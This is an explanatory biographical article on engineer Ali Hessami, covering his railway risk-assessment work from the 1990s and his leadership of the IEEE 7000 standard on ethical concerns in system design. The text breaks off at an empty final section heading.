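# Ali Hessami: from railway safety engineering to IEEE standards for AI ethics

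## Qualifications, posts and honours

Ali Hessami is a British-based engineer who specialises in systems safety, the study of how complicated systems harm people and how to prevent it. In the 1990s he worked on the risks of Britain's railways. From 2017 he turned to the ethics of technology. He chaired IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineering association IEEE on ethical concerns in system design. He also designed the process behind CertifAIEd, IEEE's brand for certifying AI products and for training and certifying professionals in AI ethics.

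A railway safety engineer has to work out how a system could hurt people before it does, decide how much danger is acceptable, and produce evidence that will satisfy an outsider. Anyone who wants to hold AI developers to ethical commitments has a similar job, except that an unfair loan refusal or a loss of privacy is much harder to count than a broken leg. The main question about Hessami's career is how much of the railway method still works for harms like these.

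Most of the public information about Hessami comes from short speaker and author biographies. IEEE.tv's *Ali Hessami*, IEEE SSIT's *Recent Advances in the Assessment and Certification of AI Ethics* (2023) and CPDP's *Ali Hessami* share whole phrases, which suggests that he supplied the text. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the details are correct.

### Hazard, risk, assurance, standard, certification

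A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident. Hessami's 2015 book chapter *A Systems View of Railway Safety and Security*, which catalogues the hazards facing rail passengers, gives the example of a train that leaves a station with a door open. A passenger could fall out, or the door could hit someone on the platform.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Complexity, Emergence and the Challenges of Assurance* (2011), which Hessami wrote with Nicos Karcanias of City University in London, defines it more exactly as the "expected value of a future loss", which means multiplying likelihood by severity. Suppose (the figures are invented) that trains on some line leave with a door open twice a year, and that one such departure in a hundred kills a passenger. The risk is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 deaths a year, or one death in fifty years. A device that keeps the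 train from moving until every door is shut would lower the risk by making such departures rarer. A known drawback of the multiplication is that it treats one death every year as equal to a crash that kills a hundred people once a century, although most people regard the crash as worse.

Hessami and Karcanias argued for starting from hazards rather than accidents, even though accidents are much easier to see. They gave three reasons: the same accident can have many different causes, legal pressure pushes investigators towards finding someone responsible, and new technology brings new kinds of accident. The third reason matters most for a technology with a short history, which has few past accidents to learn from.

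Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a required property of a system, such as safety. For the train door, it might include circuit drawings, test results, maintenance records and proof that platform staff know the dispatch procedure. Hessami and Karcanias held that when a system is too new or too complex to be judged on its record, assurance comes mainly from the quality of the process and the competence of the people involved. That is open to dispute, because a careful process can still produce a dangerous product. The position is also relevant to Hessami's later work, because he went on to chair a standard that sets out a process.

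A standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or a procedure, usually after specialists have agreed on the wording. Most standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, organisation or person meets stated criteria. For example, a standard might specify how the door mechanism must behave. The manufacturer would supply evidence from its assurance work, and a certifier would check that evidence and issue a certificate covering only the stated criteria.

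### The standards bodies and their volunteers

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association based in New York, with members worldwide. The IEEE Standards Association, which is part of it, publishes technical standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), based in Geneva, works through national committees to write international standards for electrical and electronic equipment. CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, does the same for Europe and adopts many IEC texts. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body and represents the UK in both the IEC and CENELEC.

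Engineers normally join IEC and CENELEC committees through a national body, which in Britain is BSI. A trade association, professional institution or similar organisation puts a person forward for a BSI committee, and BSI nominates experts to the European and international groups. These people are volunteers, and their employers often pay for their time. IEEE.tv describes Hessami as representing the UK at CENELEC and IEC, which almost certainly means that BSI nominated him, not that the government appointed him. None of the biographies names the organisation that put him forward.

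These committees deal with safety systems, hardware, software and cybersecurity, and also with AI according to CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection. According to IntechOpen's *Ali G. Hessami*, he also chairs GEL/9/6, a BSI subcommittee on machine learning, AI and cybersecurity in railways. Of all his posts, this one most directly connects his work on railway safety with his work on AI.

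For many IEEE projects, anyone interested can join the working group as an individual and gain a vote by attending meetings. The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) reports that Hessami joined IEEE 7000 as an ordinary committee member, then became its technical editor and later its chair.

### Education and early work

Hessami holds an honours BSc and a PhD, according to the CV in the World Science Forum's *Professor Alireza Hessami*, which accompanied the forum's 2019 meeting. Neither that CV nor the other biographies give a university, subject or year for either degree. The forum printed his full first name, Alireza, which is probably the best lead for searching thesis catalogues.

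His early professional work was in control systems, the equipment that monitors a machine or industrial plant and adjusts it to keep it working as intended. IEEE SSIT refers to advanced control systems for "business and safety critical industrial applications", and a speaker's biography, RPS Online's *Systems Safety, Security & Sustainability*, uses the same wording. The IEEE.tv version has "mission-critical" instead of "safety critical". Failure of a safety-critical system can injure people, while failure of a mission-critical one may only halt the work. These sources don't give an employer, an industry or a date, so it is unclear which term describes his work better.

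A background in control would explain a habit of thinking of hazards as states that a system may or may not enter, since control engineers think about systems in this way. This is an inference from the job description, and Hessami does not say how he moved from one field to the other.

### Employers, and Vega Systems

Railtrack, the company that owned Britain's tracks and signals after privatisation, is the first of Hessami's employers for which there is a date. Hessami wrote that he and a supporting team there largely designed and carried out a safety study of the whole national railway in 1996, and that the study took three years.

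Evidence of his posts is sparse for almost a decade after this. The catalogue entries for three of his papers show no affiliation: Hessami (1998), in *Risk*, a contribution to a symposium on safety-critical systems; Hessami (1999), in *Risk management*; and Hessami (2004), in *A systems framework for safety and security*. The 1999 abstract describes risk management as a system of principles that applies to commercial and environmental dangers as well as to safety. In the 2004 abstract, loss covers harm to people, damage to the natural habitat, and detriment to a business or to "society at large". Counting harm to society as a loss brought his safety work closer to ethics than counting only injuries would have.

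Railtrack went into administration in October 2001, and Network Rail took over its business a year later, so Hessami must have stopped working for Railtrack by the end of 2002.

The earliest dated link between Hessami and his present firm is a September 2008 conference paper, *Cybernetic safety & security, a new paradigm* (Hessami, 2008), which extended his safety framework to information systems, robotics and nanotechnology. Its database entry lists him under "Vega Systems, USA". The country looks like a cataloguing error, since the conference was in London and the biographies that give the firm a location put it in the UK.

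Hessami is Director of R&D and Innovation at Vega Systems, but the biographies do not give the date he joined. Companies House's *Company Overview for VEGA SYSTEMS LIMITED (02340549)* shows a plausible match, an active private UK company incorporated on 27 January 1989 whose business is "technical testing and analysis". The overview lists no directors, so the identification rests on the name and line of business. If it is the same firm, it is seven years older than the Railtrack study, and Hessami's connection with it could go back well before 2008.

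Kogan Page's *Ali Hessami*, from the publisher of the book on AI agents that he wrote with Nell Watson, describes his work at Vega as "building advanced conformity assurance systems", where conformity means meeting the requirements of a standard or regulation. Such a firm stands to gain when standards spread, because each new one creates organisations that need to show they comply. On that description, Hessami has a commercial interest in his field of standards work.

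It is unclear how direct the interest is. The biographies list no clients or products, and they do not show that Vega sells assessments against IEEE 7000 or under CertifAIEd. Such overlaps are common because people who know enough to draft a technical standard tend to earn their living from the subject. IEEE requires participants in its standards work to disclose their employer and other affiliations, which lets colleagues take an interest into account but does not remove it.

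### Titles and memberships

Hessami is a Chartered Engineer (CEng), the most basic of his titles for a British engineer. The Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in the UK, keeps the register. Candidates apply through a professional institution and document their education and experience. Other engineers then review the application, normally with an interview. Candidates have to show technical competence, responsibility for their work and a commitment to professional conduct. An engineering degree is the usual route but not the only one, so the title does not establish what Hessami studied.

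EurIng stands for European Engineer. Engineers Europe (formerly FEANI), a federation of national engineering associations, awards the title to people with at least seven years of approved education and experience combined. British applicants usually need to be Chartered Engineers first, so the title adds more recognition abroad than evidence of skill.

Hessami is also a Fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (FIET), the institution's highest grade of ordinary membership. Candidates apply with evidence of sustained achievement and the support of referees. The institution took its present name in 2006, after a merger, and fellows of its main predecessor kept their standing, so the title does not show when he was elected.

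Hessami is a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts (FRSA), a London charity concerned with social improvement. Fellows join by application or invitation and pay a subscription. The society looks for support for its aims and does not assess candidates' engineering work.

The World Science Forum listed Hessami as an IEEE Senior Member in 2019, and by January 2023 IEEE SSIT listed him as a Life Senior Member. A Senior Member must have at least ten years of professional practice, show significant performance over at least five of them, and supply references from other members. For "Life" status, a member must be at least 65, and their age and years of membership must total at least 100. "Life Senior Member" is easy to mistake for "Fellow", a grade that requires a nomination for distinguished work and election by the board. The board may elect no more than one in a thousand of the voting members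 in any year. None of the biographies describes Hessami as an IEEE Fellow.

### Visiting chairs and IEEE offices

According to IEEE SSIT, Hessami is a visiting professor in the Centre for Systems and Control at City, University of London, and in the School of Electronics and Information Engineering at Beijing Jiaotong University, which has its roots in railway training. Universities usually give this title to outside experts for a fixed term, often without a salary. The biographies don't give a start date for either appointment.

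There is some independent evidence of Hessami's connection with City. In *Risk and Safety in Engineering Processes*, a doctoral thesis from the university's Systems and Control Research Centre, Lucic (2010) thanked Karcanias and "Prof Ali Hessami" for their patience and guidance, and credited them with talking its author into research. So Hessami was helping a doctoral student there by September 2010, although the acknowledgement does not establish that he was a formal supervisor. Oddly, the paper that Hessami and Karcanias published the following year lists only Karcanias under City, and lists Hessami under the technical committee on systems safety and security of IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society.

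IEEE groups its members into geographical sections, which contain chapters for particular specialities. As of 2023, IEEE SSIT credited Hessami with starting and chairing two chapters in the UK and Ireland Section, one for the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society and one for the IEEE Systems Council. Kogan Page describes him as chair of the whole section but gives no dates. A section chair is a volunteer who oversees local activities and committees. The position does not include the power to approve standards, which belongs to the Standards Association.

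## Railway safety work from the 1990s onward

Railtrack took over Britain's tracks, signals and stations in April 1994, as the government broke up British Rail for sale. Separate companies now owned the infrastructure, ran the trains and maintained them, so no single operator was well placed to see the dangers of the railway as a whole. Hessami and his team at Railtrack tried to list and measure those dangers in a project he called the "risk profiling" of UK railways. The details of the method come from Hessami's own account, in a chapter he published in 2015.

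### The Railtrack study

The team divided the people at risk into passengers, workers and neighbours, meaning people who lived near the line or used its level crossings. For each group, the team assembled drawings and photographs of an ordinary day, under titles such as "A Day in the Life of a Railway Passenger". The passenger entered a station, used its facilities, waited on a platform, boarded a train, travelled, got off and left. The worker's day included planning, station duties, maintenance and driving.

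People from many parts of the industry then examined the pictures in workshops for any departure from normal behaviour that could endanger someone. The technique came from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which chemical engineers ask, at each point on a plant drawing, what would happen if a flow were too high, too low or reversed. A passenger's journey has no pipes or flow rates, so the workshops used the pictures instead of a plant drawing.

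The workshops found 101 hazards for passengers, 119 for workers and 64 for neighbours. Participants later rechecked the lists, and independent safety consultancies compared them with other sources. Workshops can identify hazards that have not yet caused an accident, which accident records cannot do. But they find only the hazards that participants think of, and checking cannot prove that a list is complete.

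Hessami's team grouped 284 hazards into core hazards, because many of them overlapped and modelling them one by one would have been slow. Each core hazard is a set of detailed hazards that share causes or belong together. His chapter describes 20 core hazards for passengers, 17 for workers and 10 for neighbours, although several cover more than one group of people.

One of them, HP506, is loss of balance (H stands for hazard and P for passenger). It covers four detailed hazards: loss of balance on the ground, on stairs and escalators, while getting on or off a train, and inside a train. The team counted everyone in a station as a passenger for this purpose. They left out falls by trespassers, falls on level crossings, falls from trains that were already moving, and known suicide attempts. Such exclusions prevent falls from being counted twice, but they can also leave some falls uncounted.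 The level crossing model omitted ordinary falls on a crossing on the assumption that HN506, the neighbours' version of loss of balance, covered them, but HN506 excluded them too.

Drawing such boundaries took judgement and affected the results. For HP516 (handling heavy loads), the team counted only cases in which someone had made an error. Hessami explained that the number of incidents would otherwise have been too high to be meaningful.

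The next step was to model each core hazard in three stages: cause, consequence and loss. Lucic, who worked in Railtrack's Risk Analysis Unit, explained how such a model works. The cause stage uses a fault tree to show which failures can produce the hazard alone and which must happen together. The consequence stage is a series of barriers, each of which may stop the hazard from becoming an accident. A barrier can be physical, such as a fire alarm, procedural, such as an evacuation drill, or circumstantial, meaning luck. The loss stage measures the outcome in injuries, deaths, money, delay or environmental damage.

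Suppose, with invented figures, that passengers getting on and off trains lose their balance 10,000 times a year and handrails prevent a fall 90% of the time. If 5% of the 1,000 falls that still happen cause a serious injury, and ten serious injuries count as one death, the annual loss is 50 serious injuries, or 5 equivalent deaths. Better handrails that prevented a fall 95% of the time would halve the loss to 2.5. The railway could then compare that gain with the cost of the handrails, or with what the same money would achieve at level crossings.

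The reliability of this comparison depends on its inputs, which varied in quality. For trains running into the buffers at the end of a line, the team took the causes from an industry incident database and Health and Safety Executive reports, but relied on expert judgement for the consequences.

The study's 1996 date and three-year length are hard to reconcile with the 1997 report that Hessami cited for the hazard counts. The team could have started in 1994 and finished with that report, or started in 1996, reported the hazards in 1997 and completed the models around 1999. Hessami's remark that the "Day in the Life" scenarios alone took three years supports the earlier timetable. The 1996 date probably means only that the work was under way that year, which is true of both timetables.

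### Tolerable hazard rates and safety integrity levels

The same calculation can run in reverse. An analyst starts from the amount of harm the railway is prepared to accept and works back to the tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate at which a given hazard may occur. According to Hessami, the Railtrack study produced these rates for all its published hazard groups, for suppliers to use.

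TR 50451, a CENELEC technical report on allocating safety requirements, divides the work between railway companies and suppliers. The infrastructure manager and train operators identify the hazards of the whole railway, analyse the risks and set a tolerable rate for each hazard, in consultation with the safety regulator. Suppliers then work out which hazards their equipment could contribute to, and take a share of the tolerable rate for each one.

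Suppose, again with invented figures, that operators will tolerate a hazard at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about once in 1,100 years of continuous operation, and that any one of ten independent causes could produce it. Dividing this rate equally among the causes allows each to occur at no more than 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about once in 11,000 years. The division works only if the list of causes is complete and the causes are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, one power cut could disable three protections at once.

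Because no supplier can test a product for 11,000 years, engineers also use a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rigorously a safety function must be designed, checked and tested. Under EN 50129, CENELEC's standard for electronic signalling equipment, a tolerable rate of at least 10⁻⁸ but below 10⁻⁷ per hour requires SIL 3. A rate of at least 10⁻⁹ but below 10⁻⁸ requires SIL 4, the strictest grade. The rate for each supplier in the example falls just inside the SIL 3 range. The grade matters most for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wearing out at a measurable rate.

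Hessami thought the industry rarely worked in this way, and called its approach "disjointed and market driven". He also warned countries against copying each other's requirements, because national culture strongly influences both the hazards and what people will accept. If he is right, every country needs its own study, which is expensive.

Railway standards divide a project into about a dozen phases, from first concept to decommissioning, and place the specification of safety requirements in the fourth. Hessami also criticised this timing, calling it "unreal and untrue", because engineers know many of the requirements at the start from past systems, contracts and regulations.

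### Two claims about the study

Hessami wrote in 2015 that the only system-level study of the whole UK railway was his own. This is hard to reconcile with the Safety Risk Model, which Britain's rail safety body has maintained since 2001. According to Global Railway Review, a trade magazine, Railtrack began the first industry-wide risk assessment. A new organisation, Railway Safety, took it over after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999 and published the first version of the model in January 2001. Robinson, Railway Safety's head of risk assessment, described the model in the presentation *Human Factor Precursors in Railway Data Bases* as covering "all known hazards and their consequences" on the infrastructure that Railtrack controlled.

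Gilchrist and Harrison (2021) wrote in *Developing a new Safety Risk Model (SRM) methodology for the GB rail industry* that the industry had based its safety management on the model for "the best part of two decades". RSSB, the successor to Railway Safety, has since reached version 9 of the model. According to RSSB's *Safety Risk Analysis*, the industry also uses the model's estimates to calibrate other tools, such as Network Rail's tool for level crossings.

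Hessami's claim might hold in a weaker form if the Safety Risk Model grew out of his study. The two have much in common. Slides that Railtrack's safety directorate presented in December 2000 show fault trees for causes, event trees for consequences, and results in equivalent fatalities per year. Muttram (2002) also recorded in *Railway Safety's Safety Risk Model* that Railway Safety was formed from that directorate. But none of these accounts mentions Hessami or the risk profiling project, so the link is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if the link is real, another organisation rebuilt the model and updated it for years, which makes it a second study in any ordinary sense.

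His sentence could also mean that no country except the UK had made such a study. The British evidence isn't enough to settle that. Lucic's thesis includes a "high level railway system study" for Poland that identified hazards and derived safety requirements. That study might be a counterexample, depending on how much of the network it covered.

Hessami is the only source for the other claim, that the Railtrack study influenced TR 50451. The timing fits, since CENELEC first issued the document in 1999, and so does the content, since both rely on operators to publish tolerable rates for suppliers. A common source would explain the similarity equally well. Global Railway Review noted that the British railway learned from how the nuclear, chemical, and oil and gas industries managed risk, and engineers from other countries could have done the same.

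In *Review of LUQRA and RSSB SRM*, written for the rail regulator, Taig (2012) examined the Safety Risk Model and London Underground's equivalent. Taig advised the regulator to rely on both, insofar as they gave a better picture of current risk than anything else could. But neither model showed how uncertain its estimates were or where they had come from, so a reader could not tell a figure based on thousands of recorded falls from one agreed by a few experts. RSSB was already working on the problem, but this weakness in national models matters for any later use of the method.

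### European train control and SAMRail

Hessami managed the safety analysis of the European Train Control System (ETCS) for the European Commission, according to the biography in *Modern Railway Engineering* (Hessami, 2018). ETCS sends driving instructions to a display in the cab and applies the brakes if the train goes too fast or too far. It is part of a wider programme, the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), and is meant to let trains cross borders without a different signalling system for each country.

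Lucic described what is almost certainly the same project, which used methods and software from Railtrack's Risk Analysis Unit. The engineers had no finished system to photograph, as there had been in the British study. They had three planned technical solutions, no detailed specification, and different operating rules in each country. So they described the railway from the point of view of a train, which must always be in one of 13 states, such as shunting, protected movement or emergency. For each state they drew every message and command that passed between driver, signaller and equipment. Workshop participants then asked what would happen if a message failed to arrive, or came early or late.

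This produced about 150 hazards, which the team sorted into 10 core hazards and later split into 19. Lucic's account therefore supports Hessami's statement that ETCS adopted the core hazard idea, though Lucic was Hessami's colleague and later his student. The final model combined 40 smaller models and contained 583 basic failures and 499 barriers. For data, the team created a "virtual" railway with speeds, traffic and staffing taken from five European high-speed lines.

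The first forecasts, which included 2.6 collisions and 1.1 derailments a year, missed the Commission's safety targets. One target was a yearly risk of death of about one in 300,000 for each passenger. The team compared the forecasts with accident reports and corrected the data and logic until they accepted the model as representative. These accidents had happened on older railways, so agreement with them is weaker evidence about a system that nobody had yet built. The engineers then used the model to calculate tolerable hazard rates and assign SILs to the parts of the control system.

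According to his 2018 biography, Hessami also led the development of a safety management system in SAMRail, a project that supported the European railway safety directive. The directive, which the EU adopted in 2004, requires infrastructure managers and train operators to run such systems, which are organised procedures for controlling risk, training staff and learning from accidents. The biography is the only source for his role in SAMRail and for his position as manager of the ETCS analysis.

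### Risk, safety and security: the papers of 1999 and 2004

During this work, Hessami was trying to turn it into a general theory. In the 1999 paper, he argued that risk management had failed to keep up with technology and remained "largely subjective". His system of principles was meant to make an organisation anticipate possible losses and act in time to prevent or reduce them. The paper also presents systematic risk management as a basic part of the safety case, which is the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to operate.

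In the 2004 paper, Hessami extended the argument from safety to security. He objected that traditional safety engineering concentrated on why equipment fails and neglected the human side. Later approaches had also considered the accidents that might follow and the harm to people, but he wanted a single assurance framework that included security. He considered security similar to safety, the main difference being that the harm is deliberate.

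Much of the method carries over. People in a workshop can list the ways into a signalling centre as well as the ways to fall on a staircase, and barriers matter in both cases. The numbers carry over less well, because the share of 10⁻⁸ per hour in the earlier example depends on causes occurring at random and independently. An attacker can choose the worst moment, trigger several causes together and change tactics after a failure. The past rate of attacks is therefore a poor guide to the future rate, even if the list of hazards is excellent.

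The Railtrack study had not covered security threats. Hessami attributed this to the priorities of the time and, in 2015, called for a similar national catalogue of threats and vulnerabilities.

### Software standards and machine learning

Hessami's 2018 biography lists him as a convenor, or working group leader, for the review of two CENELEC documents. One is TR 50506-1, which gives guidance on cross-acceptance, the use of one country's approval of a product to support its approval in another. Cross-acceptance seems slightly at odds with his warning about copying national safety requirements, but the two are compatible if countries can reuse evidence about a product while each decides how much risk to accept.

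The other document is EN 50128, the standard for safety-related railway software, which CENELEC replaced with EN 50716 in 2023. The 2011 edition contains binding descriptions of ten roles, including designer, tester, validator and assessor, with the minimum competence for each. Hessami thought it might be the first standard to formalise human competence this way. He conceded that the descriptions looked "simplistic and potentially inadequate", but considered it significant that a standard about process had begun to deal with people at all. He was a convenor for the standard's review, so not a neutral judge of it, and he did not say who had written the role descriptions.

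This type of standard is harder to apply to software that learns from data. Testers can check a conventional program's code against written requirements. A camera system that learns from thousands of pictures to spot people on the track contains no written rule for what a person looks like, so engineers have to judge it largely by its training data and its performance in tests. GEL/9/6, the BSI subcommittee that Hessami now chairs, covers such software. His 2018 biography mentions a CENELEC group on railway cybersecurity but not GEL/9/6, so he probably became chair later.

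### Weighted Factors Analysis and the competence framework

Hessami used Weighted Factors Analysis (WeFA) for questions such as whether an engineer is good enough for a job, where many things help or hinder to different degrees. Fault trees, which suit equipment that either works or fails, are less useful for such questions. In WeFA, a group of experts agrees on a goal, then names the drivers that support it and the inhibitors that work against it. Each driver or inhibitor becomes a smaller goal with its own drivers and inhibitors, and the group continues until further detail adds nothing.

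*Competence Matters More than Knowledge*, a 2007 paper by Hessami and Moore, presented an early version of Hessami's competence framework, with five drivers and three inhibitors. They argued that knowledge has little value until somebody can apply it well. Both then worked for Atkins, an engineering consultancy in London, where Hessami spent part of the period between Railtrack and Vega Systems.

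The version in Hessami's 2015 chapter has six drivers: knowledge of the field; skill and experience; behaviour and its psychological and physical basis; efficiency; quality and consistency; and adaptability and creativity. The three inhibitors are a lack of new learning, a lack of practice, and repeated errors and violations. Repeated errors and violations replaced "rapid change in the domain", which describes the job more than the person doing it.

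The top level of the tree is the same for every occupation, while the lower levels adapt it to a particular role. As a hypothetical example, a signalling tester's lack of practice might depend on the number of months since their last live test. The experts who build the tree also give each factor a weight, a step Hessami called calibration. The tree then goes through review and validation before use. Each factor also needs a measurement scale. The resulting profile shows where a person needs training and can place them on one of five levels, from apprentice to leader. Hessami intended it for staff development and did not want employers to use it against people.

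Neither publication gives a formula for combining the weights into a score. Hessami and Moore suggested only that a program "could compute a score" from the weights and the assessor's ratings. Lucic had used WeFA on a railway project and found it especially helpful for gathering expert knowledge at a strategic level, but wrote in 2010 that no general mathematical theory was available for the quantified version. People had tried Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities, and fuzzy logic, which handles partial truth.

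The missing formula matters because the same weights can lead to different decisions. Suppose that knowledge and experience count equally, and that one candidate scores 5 for knowledge and 1 for experience while another scores 3 for both. Both average 3, but the first would fail if candidates needed at least 2 on every factor. For safety work, requiring a minimum is surely better, since excellent theoretical knowledge does not make up for never having done the job.

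The weights are a matter of opinion. Hessami argued that they should be, up to a point, because a local panel makes the framework fit the values, preferences and culture of the place that will use it. That is a reasonable defence of weights for one employer, but it means that two organisations could rate the same engineer differently. Relying on local opinion is also in tension with his repeated complaint that safety management depends too much on subjective opinion. Review by outsiders would help, as would comparing people's ratings with their later mistakes. Hessami called for validation but did not report such a comparison.

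Hessami and Moore had a more practical way to check the ratings, though not the weights. An assessor emails a candidate one question at a time, such as how they obtained the information for an important decision. The candidate replies with a short statement and attaches supporting documents. Over three to six months, at 15 to 30 minutes a week, this produces a file that a second assessor can check against the published standard for the job.

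## Leading the IEEE 7000 standard, 2017 to 2021

In 2017 Hessami joined an IEEE working group that wanted to give engineers a procedure for handling ethical problems from the first idea for a product onwards, much as railway standards do for safety. The project was about a year old and had grown out of a wider IEEE effort on the ethics of AI.

### The Global Initiative and the 7000 series

IEEE launched that effort, the Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, in April 2016. Its main text is *Ethically Aligned Design*, which guides people who build such systems through ethical problems. According to IEEE Standards University, more than 100 people from AI, ethics, policy, universities and business wrote the first version, which contained over 80 issues and recommendations. IEEE revised the guide in 2019, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best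 practices of Responsible AI* (2025).

The initiative also recommended new standards to the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). The first was P7000 (the P marks a standard still in draft). IEEE SA approved the project on 30 June 2016, and the IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016) gives 16 September as the date of the working group's first meeting. By March 2017 there were also groups on transparency and data privacy. In *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification*, Hessami (2024) listed 15 standards and drafts in the series, on subjects including algorithmic bias, children's data and the trustworthiness of news sources.

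### How Hessami became chair

John C. Havens, the executive director of the Global Initiative, chaired the P7000 group when the March 2017 issue of IEEE Standards University came out. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business, was vice chair from 2016 until the project ended. IEEE.tv dates Hessami's appointment as technical editor to 2017, and the CV that the World Science Forum published in 2019 lists him as chair, so he took over between March 2017 and the 2019 forum. No source gives the exact date, explains the change or mentions anyone who held the post between Havens and him.

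When the standard was completed, the other officers were Zvikomborero Murahwi, the secretary, and Annette Reilly, who had succeeded Hessami as technical editor, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard.

Hessami does not seem to have published his reasons for moving from safety to ethics, and the biographies list only his appointments. The closest thing is a keynote at embedded world, a trade event for the embedded systems industry, in which he explained why AI ethics had become urgent but did not describe his own change of direction. He argued that earlier automation had never involved machines "deciding our fate and our rights" without a human approving the decision first. A safety engineer might well see such decisions as a new way for systems to harm people.

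Spiekermann contributed more to the text of the standard than Hessami did. According to her history of the drafting, *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022), the group started from her textbook *Ethical IT Innovation*. Members decided early on that the standard should not be mainly about AI, because that would have narrowed its purpose. Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017, and four subgroups then worked on the order of the steps, control over data, risk-based design and the ethical foundations. After a 2018 draft was tested in case studies, the group spent two years revising it and answered more than a thousand comments. Seventy-seven experts voted on the result, with 93% in favour, and IEEE SA approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021.

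A technical editor keeps a draft consistent, and a chair runs the meetings and steers the group towards agreement. Hessami could influence the text in both roles, but no source credits him with a particular passage. Crediting him with the part about risk, which looks most like his railway work, would be especially unsafe because Spiekermann's textbook already used risk assessment in design before he joined. He also may not have been the only railway engineer in the group. Its 43 listed members include a Rod Muttram, probably the same Muttram who described Britain's Safety Risk Model in 2002.

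### The process, step by step

In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explained how the standard works in practice. Both had helped create the method as members of the working group. One of their cases is an app that tracks customers' positions in a fashion shop for older people so that staff can find anyone who needs help.

The team begins by describing what the system will do, where people will use it and whom it will affect. The shop's system will affect at least the customers, the sales staff and any outside company that supplies the location service. The team also has to work out how much control it has over such suppliers, since one that sold data on customers' movements could undo all the other precautions.

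Next, the team asks the people affected, or their representatives, what they value. It uses three questions taken from moral philosophy:

- What benefits and harms would follow if the system came into wide use? (utilitarianism)
- How would it affect people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which personal principles does the team think society should preserve? (duty ethics)

The standard encourages a further question where the local culture has its own ethical tradition. In the shop, a customer might say help would come sooner. A sales assistant might worry about becoming less attentive to people who had not used the app, and a designer might insist a shop should never track anyone without their agreement.

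Students in Vienna analysed this case. One group had read a list of common ethical principles and named privacy as the most important issue. Another group had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to older customers. They concluded that helpfulness mattered most, and that customers would share their location in return for it. Spiekermann and Winkler took this as a warning against starting from ready-made lists. But only the second group had visited the shop, and the visit may explain the result better than the list does.

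The team then sorts the answers into core values, such as helpfulness, and the specific qualities that make them up, such as quick access to staff. People rarely mention every aspect of a value like privacy, so the team adds the missing ones from law and philosophy.

Managers and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. They consider, among other things, whether the organisation would be using people merely as a means, whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking, and what existing ethical guidelines recommend. Law and human rights agreements can raise a value's rank. Even if the shop's customers put helpfulness first, privacy might rank above it or close behind because of data protection law.

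The team now turns each quality into an ethical value requirement, which states what the organisation or the system must do. For privacy, Spiekermann and Winkler suggested that customers should be able to consent easily, based on information "comprehensible for laypeople". For helpfulness, the team might require that an assistant reach nine out of ten callers within two minutes (an invented figure). The standard's users can set such thresholds and test the system against them later.

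After that, the team looks for threats, which are anything that could make a requirement fail, and adds a control for each one. If customers might get lost in the app's menus, a large green help button is a control. If there might be too few assistants to answer the calls, the shop has to hire more, because software can't solve that problem. If someone could misuse old location data, the app could delete it when the customer leaves. For systems with more at stake, such as those that affect health, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and records the risk that remains.

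Throughout, the team keeps a Value Register, a numbered record that links each value to its requirements, threats and controls. An inspector who wanted to know why the app deletes its data could follow the numbers back to the consent requirement and the ranking of privacy. The register also covers unexpected effects after launch. If managers began using the app's response times to discipline assistants, the team could record this and repeat the analysis.

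### Comparison with the safety life cycle

Much of this would be familiar to a railway engineer, who identifies hazards, assesses the risk, sets requirements and verifies that the finished system meets them. Threats in IEEE 7000 resemble the causes in a fault tree, and controls resemble barriers. The standard also has an annex on the "Case for Ethics", a term similar to "safety case".

IEEE 7000 starts while the product is still a concept, which fits Hessami's complaint that railway standards leave safety requirements until too late. A case study with a telemedicine company supports starting this early, because the company had already fixed its business purpose when the ethical analysis began, and its managers were reluctant to change it.

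Weighted Factors Analysis may also have influenced IEEE 7000. The standard defines a value disposition as a system characteristic that is an "enabler or inhibitor" of values, which resembles Hessami's drivers and inhibitors. But Spiekermann and Winkler traced their scheme of values to the philosopher Max Scheler, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

However, an IEEE 7000 team looks for good effects as well as harm. Students who analysed the telemedicine platform found 54 ways it could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote. IEEE SA's *IEEE Launches New Standard to Address Ethical Concerns During Systems Design* (2021) also contrasted the standard with traditional risk assessment, which may focus largely on physical harm.

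The arithmetic used in railway safety does not work for ethical values, because there is no agreed rate for converting lost privacy into faster service. People also disagree far more about values than about injuries, which nobody wants. For example, one customer may welcome tracking that another hates.

IEEE 7000 relies on ranking values instead. Spiekermann and Winkler wrote that teams should not treat core values as trade-offs, but this is hard to avoid in practice. If the shop kept a month of location data, it could plan its staffing better and serve people faster, though customers would have less privacy. The team could use the ranking to decide which value to favour, but not how much of the other to give up.

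Railway suppliers have to meet tolerable hazard rates that operators set, whereas under IEEE 7000 the team designing the product sets its own thresholds within the law. A shop that promised help within ten minutes would pass its own test more easily than one that promised it within two.

### Adoption, uses and criticism

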